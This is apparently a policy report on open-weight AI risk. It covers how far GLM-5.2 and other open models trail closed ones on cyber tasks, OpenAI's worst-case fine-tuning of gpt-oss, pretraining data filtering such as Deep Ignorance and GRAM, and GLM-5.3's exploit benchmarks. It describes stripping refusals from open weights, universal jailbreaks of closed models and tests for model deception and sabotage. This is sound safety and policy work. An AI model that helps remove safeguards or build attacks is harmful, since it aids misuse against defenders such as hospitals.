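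CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did refuse most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building attacks but didn't state a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to the second kind. Someone who runs the weights on their own computers can also remove the refusals.

A weaker model that helps may be more useful to someone who wants to do harm than a stronger one that refuses. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made the same point when he said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". An open model could therefore pose more risk than the closed ones even if it trails them on every benchmark. How much more depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, which a lag measured in months doesn't capture.

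### What an attempt costs

AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full run of the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

GLM-5.2 also saves money outside security work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that developers could use it to get coding and agent abilities similar to those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. CAISI's PortBench results suggest that this comparison overstates GLM-5.2's ability at difficult programming.

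Evaluators usually give every model the same number of tokens. If they gave each model the same number of dollars instead, DeepSeek V4-Pro could make 71 attempts at the network for every one by Opus. Extra attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally, but do little for one that always stalls at the same step. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, but the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Outside a simulation, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

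Token prices leave out part of the cost for organisations that run a model themselves. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 750 gigabytes in the version CAISI tested. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* adds that these organisations have to handle access controls, logging and monitoring.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI has since published narrower comparisons, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects. The table sets them beside the other estimates.

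| Evaluator | Date | What was compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open models since 2023, general index | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models of 2026, general index | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ability | 4 |
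| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | nearly 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open models, questions about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 |

Hugging Face's fall report gave a range of two to five months.

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the spread. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven behind in the simulated network, although the same institute ran both tests. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 32-step task in 52% of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in only 19%.

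Some estimates of the gap may be too high because the evaluators made little effort to get the best performance from an open model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. Scores also depend on the software that lets a model use tools and divide up its work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best such software raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, by almost 40%.

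Other estimates of the gap may be too low. Epoch says open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 only partly support this. Converted to odds of success, Opus 4.8's scores are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench. GPT-5.5's are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test but 5 times on the private one.

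A second reason for underestimates is that companies don't release all their best closed models, and an index can include only models with enough published results. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, open developers are three months further behind than the release dates suggest.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing because the estimates differ so much in method. AISI's estimate of the gap on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. Epoch's October estimate for cyber tasks is at the top of AISI's July range, but the two used different tests.

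### What policymakers can take from the number

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use it to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A lag of 4 to 7 months would bring comparable open models between August and November.

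AISI warned that its figure could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, but in this case it was a reasonable guide. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. This one case is little reason to expect the next jump to reach open models as quickly.

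The lag does not show how dangerous an open model is, because a model four months behind a harmless one is also harmless. A government worried about attacks on small company networks needs to know whether any open model can carry one out, and Kimi K3's single complete run is better evidence on that than its distance from the frontier. The lag in one field also can't be used to estimate the lag in another. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities, so they can't show how far open models trail in biology.

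When the frontier is moving faster, the same lag means a larger gap in ability. Whether four months is long enough depends on who has to prepare. Papadatos points out that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

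## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

Estimates of the frontier gap mostly describe models as their developers released them. Anyone who downloads the weights can train a model further, so the released version may not be its most dangerous form. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to estimate what someone determined to misuse it could do with it.

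### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how the model is used, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that a hosting site can stop new downloads, but people who already have the weights can keep them and pass them on. Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but by March 2023 people were sharing it over peer-to-peer networks. A developer can publish a safer version later, but users can keep running the old one.

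The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that trained refusals give little lasting protection, because people can remove them much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one. Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prompts defeat a model's refusals across many topics, but xAI and Google can patch those models.

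A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, but publication can't be reversed, which is a strong reason to test first. OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025). OpenAI's Aidan Clark added, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

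### The simulated attacker

The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI did its worst-case tests on the larger one.

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such figures describe only the released version. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which is probably better than most attackers could obtain.

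The team made three versions of gpt-oss and kept them all private. The first no longer refused requests. They trained the second on biology tasks with a web browser and the third on hacking puzzles.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "High" threshold for each type of dangerous ability it tracks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but the team left this out of its worst-case tests because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

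Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both fields, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 shows roughly how dangerous gpt-oss could become, and the comparison with the open models shows how much its release would add to the danger they already pose.

### Results in biology and hacking

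The table gives the main biology results for the specially trained version. The expert scores are the ones OpenAI used for comparison.

| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss against experts | gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below |
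| TroubleshootingBench (the same for unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

Testing only the released version can be misleading. On the long-answer test, that version scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training. The comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain the other open models in the same way.

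Extra training made little difference to hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and abandoning promising approaches, more than a lack of security knowledge. They estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but making them on a live system would risk detection.

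OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

### Outside reviewers and OpenAI's own judgement

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It added training data on finding errors in lab procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and reran the models.

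The reviewers had less influence over how OpenAI interpreted the scores. METR (2025) notes that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, and that a slightly weaker gpt-oss must be too, therefore depended heavily on that one test. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap. Results on the new TroubleshootingBench somewhat supported OpenAI's judgement, because o3 also fell short of the expert score on that test.

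Whether the models beat the experts also depends on which expert score OpenAI uses. On the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, a score that only a fifth of the individual experts exceeded. None beat 80%, the score OpenAI got by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them.

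Critics can fairly object that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result, while having an interest in releasing the model. METR's review was only a partial check, because OpenAI limited it to improvements that would take no more than 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's text. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

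In OpenAI's defence, it published its method and much of the outside criticism, so others can dispute its reasoning. Anyone can also repeat the tests on the published weights, although a worrying result would come too late to stop the release. Under some proposals for compulsory testing, someone other than the developer would decide whether to release a model.

### Marginal risk, step by step

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues divide this kind of assessment into six steps, based on methods from computer security. The steps apply to the biology tests of gpt-oss as follows.

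1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. OpenAI considered a well-funded attacker who retrains the model, and asked whether the result could help a novice. It did not consider a biology company that does much more extensive training and then publishes its own version.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the new model. A novice could already use web searches, closed models and other open models. OpenAI tested the other models, but it did not test novices working without AI.
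3. Identify existing defences. Some companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for, for example. The study does not measure how well such defences work.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. This was the study's main contribution. It found a small possible increase in biological ability over existing open models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies that others hold, so any new defence has to work outside the model. Wallace and colleagues call for investment in such defences but don't estimate what they could achieve.
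6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The team lists several, including small training sets, noisy scores and the use of harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

The study therefore provides good evidence about how gpt-oss compares with other models, but much less about how many attacks would succeed because of it.

Marginal risk can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps in 2024, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and there was no good defence. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they reviewed had left at least one step incomplete.

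The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding a model back, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### When every release moves the baseline

A developer that considers only marginal risk can justify each release by comparing it with the previous one, so small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers release any model that scores at most 3 points above the best existing open model on a test of dangerous knowledge. After ten such releases, the best open model could score 30 points higher.

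The estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss fell within weeks, while OpenAI was still testing it, because other developers released new open models. At first, the main open model for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

People who judge releases by marginal risk can reply that holding back gpt-oss would not have removed those models from the internet. That is true of a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the dangerous ability of released models can keep rising. A fixed limit on that ability would stop the drift. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, and OpenAI did check gpt-oss against its High threshold. But outsiders can't tell whether that threshold will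 stay fixed, because OpenAI hasn't published it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers regularly review how much a series of releases has added in total. It also argues for a lower limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can modify them and the developer can't restrict their use.

### Better tools and real attacks

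Pre-release tests use the tools available at the time, but weights can circulate for years. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software to run gpt-oss and acknowledge that a system that divides the work among several agents might do better. Success rates on hacking tasks also rise when evaluators let models use more compute, according to UK AI Security Institute evidence cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

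OpenAI assumed a highly capable attacker, which leaves some margin for such improvements. The team also tried several ways to improve the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points. Someone with better tools in 2026 would probably use them on a newer model, since many open-weight models have overtaken gpt-oss. But this last point holds only because developers kept releasing stronger weights, which raises the problem of the moving baseline again.

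Test scores can overstate real danger because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

Scores can also understate the danger. OpenAI's hacking data contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and its tests did not measure how easily people could run each model. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs a large server, while gpt-oss fits on one chip, so gpt-oss could be useful to more attackers even if the two scored the same. Poor results are more informative than good ones, because a model that can't complete a simulated attack probably lacks skills it would need for a real one,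 while a model that succeeds may still fail against a defended network.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case assessments of open models need to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### Which developers have followed

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, took a similar approach with Inkling, an open-weight model it released on 15 July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study of worst-case abilities and checks by four outside organisations. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, the tests included versions with refusals suppressed.

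The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, or its handling of images and audio, might make harmful abilities easier to use, a question OpenAI's scores had not settled.

Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. The American and British governments tested the model only after its release.

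In November, Zhipu and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open-weight release. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.3 in stages, giving security partners access before it published the weights. The framework makes recommendations and does not report a worst-case test of either model.

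Developers' safety practices were already uneven in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, and that Mistral had published a framework for filtering inputs but no further tests of dangerous abilities. More than a year later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new open model with what people can already use.

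## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Since people who download a model's weights can train away its refusals, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch on web text, using a filter to remove one subject. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, chose knowledge related to biological weapons as its test case. Unlike quality filters such as FineWeb-Edu's, which keep the text that teaches a model most, this filter selects by subject and so discards some well-written science.

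### A two-stage filter

The team started with text from DCLM. In the first stage, a program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B had picked out of scientific papers on sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data and skipped the slower second stage. In that stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents sorted the remaining documents into those that were actually about the sensitive topics and those that were harmless.

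O'Brien and colleagues also tried discarding everything that the word search flagged. This "strong" filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% from a short final stage with more scientific text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0%. In a test set, the word search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless, so the strong filter probably discards a lot of ordinary biology and medicine.

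Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the text would add 0.83% to the compute used for training. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to reach that total.

### Scores on biology and everything else

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are fairly harmless but cover subjects close to dangerous ones, so they call what it measures "biothreat proxy" knowledge. The test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly when shown only the choices. The team dropped those questions. They also made a second version that hides the choices and checks which answer the model gives the highest probability.

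| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

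The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over the 25% expected from chance when the choices were shown. Their general scores barely changed, apart from a 7-point rise on LAMBADA with the weak filter. Removing biology text is unlikely to have caused that rise, so small differences between these models probably mean little.

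Even the unfiltered model was weak in biology. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens because the model had by then passed 50% on the original test. Current open-weight models of the same size are much better. The results show that a filter can stop a weak model from learning a subject, which is easier than stopping a strong one.

### How long the effect lasted

"Deep Ignorance" mainly compares filtering with "circuit breaking", a safeguard that developers add after pretraining by training the model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity. On direct questions, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering.

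The two methods differed much more once the team trained the models further. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as many steps as the safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is a practical advantage because many companies adapt open-weight models to their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

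The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, and that anyone able to run a hundred training steps could run thousands. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably need more expertise, though nobody knows how good it would have to be. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

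### Text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods was effective when the team both trained the model further and supplied the text.

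O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model. This is reassuring when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a capable agent can gather and combine many documents. The same weakness can be useful in closed models, because a company could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and give vetted researchers a version connected to a database that contains it.

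The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping to make the subject harder to relearn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why toxicity is different

Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text in pretraining can even help. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, to which they added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an often abusive forum, ranging from 0% to 25% of the data. They then reduced the models' toxicity by "steering", which shifts a model's internal activity as it writes.

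The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts to models trained on data with 10% 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Loss measures the damage to general ability, and lower is better.

| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
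| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was less than half as toxic as the one trained without it when steering reduced their general ability by about the same amount (a loss of 2.85 to 2.88). Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less effect on anything else. The benefit shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data. It was also smaller when the team used ordinary fine-tuning instead of steering. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers gave a toxicity score of 37.6 with 10% 4chan data and 39.3 without.

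Without steering, the model trained on 4chan is the more toxic of the two (top row of the table). This is a serious drawback for an open-weight release, because users run the model themselves and can leave out the steering.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. A model doesn't need rare facts to insult someone or go along with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behaviour doesn't make it impossible. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

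### Later tests

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A page on another subject can contain a few sensitive sentences, and models learn from them. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from short quotations on English pages. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

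Filtering had more effect on larger models. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When the team removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can be trained to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily get them to refuse questions on one branch and answer those on another.

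Their results on further training were less encouraging than those of *Deep Ignorance*. To predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model, the largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much further training as a model with a safeguard added after pretraining. The largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much. The two studies don't contradict each other, because *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions and used a different safeguard for comparison, but the tenfold advantage it found may not hold generally.

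In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) added a second defence. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much further training each model needed to match an unfiltered one, as a multiple of the amount needed with document filtering alone.

| Parameters | Token filtering | Filtering, then a later safeguard | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
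|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The trend is promising, but the largest model still needed only about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly 0.01% of its pretraining data. It also got somewhat worse at biology.

The clearest warning that the effects of filtering may not last comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They left viral proteins out of the training data of specialised biology models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. But a modest amount of further training restored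 nearly all of the lost ability. This took more compute for larger models, though even the largest needed little.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are the largest in these studies, but Meta's Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many parameters. The Stanford finding that large models can eventually gain from unfiltered text may also matter at that scale, because a filter that drops 8% of documents removes some useful text along with the dangerous material.

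### Removable modules

Filtering the training data produces one model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer that also wants a version for vetted virologists has to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method called GRAM that provides both versions from one training run.

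GRAM adds small modules to every layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, the main network learns as usual. When it trains on virology, the virology module is switched on and learns from the text. In the GRAM paper's main experiment, the main network also learned from about half of the sensitive batches, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes it as frozen during this step. After training, the developer can delete a module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge.

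The team tested four subjects in an 800-million-parameter model: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each subject's module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

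GRAM did better than filtering when the team labelled only half of the training data. GRAM's model predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. A filter can't remove a document that nobody has identified as sensitive, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier paper on GRAM's approach, calls good labels at scale a critical challenge. But a GRAM module that has begun to specialise in virology also seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

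In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work as one of several possible "promising methods for improving the safety of open-weights models". A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter, the company's Judd Rosenblatt proposed in The Wall Street Journal building the world's most capable open-weight model in America, with its dangerous abilities removed in this way.

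The evidence doesn't yet support such an ambitious plan. Roland and colleagues tested whether deleted knowledge would come back by training the models on about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with substantially more. They measured only how well the models predicted text and don't know how later training as an assistant would affect the separation. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

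### Hacking and general coding skill

Biology suits filtering because much of the sensitive knowledge is in specialised papers, while hacking depends more on general programming skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to follow what a program does and notice a case that the programmer missed, much as it would to fix an ordinary bug. If every document about attacks were removed, the model would still learn that skill from other code, and removing that code too would ruin it as a programming assistant.

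OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss support this view. The researchers thought that missing security knowledge was not the main obstacle for that model. If they were right, removing such knowledge may not stop a model that plans better.

GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle the question. It trained on about 40 million tokens of research papers, while the main network trained on ordinary code. After removing the module, the team tested how well the model predicted such papers, but not whether it could still break into computer systems.

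Kimi K3's relatively poor cybersecurity scores are weak evidence on the other side, because a lack of hacking text in its training data is only one possible explanation.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive security. A filter could plausibly remove some specialised knowledge, such as how past attacks worked. But an agent with web access could look much of that up, and filtered models are good at using text they are given. Filtering is therefore unlikely to be enough to limit hacking by a model that is already a strong programmer.

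### The technical agenda

The paper by Casper and colleagues, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in March 2026, sets out 16 open problems in five areas:

- **Training data.** Developers need to know which harms filtering can prevent, how to filter many languages and kinds of media, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.
- **Training methods.** Safeguards added after pretraining need to last longer. In a talk, Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, said that the best usually survive a few dozen steps of hostile training, or a couple of hundred at most.
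- **Tests with modified weights.** Evaluators need agreed ways to measure what a model can do after someone has altered it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.
- **Staged release.** A developer might publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers while it watches for problems. Such arrangements still have to be made secure and efficient.
- **Tracing.** Watermarks and similar methods could help investigators work out which model a modified copy came from.

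Better filters could also help censors. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that simple keyword rules can remove particular facts or historical events from a model's training data. If someone filters a public dataset this way, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing. Publishing the filtering rules would help outsiders detect such omissions, but a detailed list of removed documents could guide people looking for dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the removed text.

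Most companies disclose much less. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. This makes it hard to learn from failures. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, but that precisely comparing it with more successful filters is difficult because developers often don't publish such details.

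## GLM-5.3: releasing a model with strong hacking ability

If filtering can't easily keep a strong programming model from learning to hack, its developer has to decide what to do with the weights. Zhipu faced this decision with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026, said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety work before publishing them in late August. By the end of October, two governments, a competitor and a security company had tested the model.

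### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Zhipu reported results on three tests of hacking ability in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. In CyberGym, a model must find known security flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it must turn flaws into working attacks, called exploits. ExploitBench gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, while ExploitGym counts how many of 869 tasks a model completes within a time limit.

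| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. The model card lists the scores under Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen of Reuters attribute them to Mythos 5.

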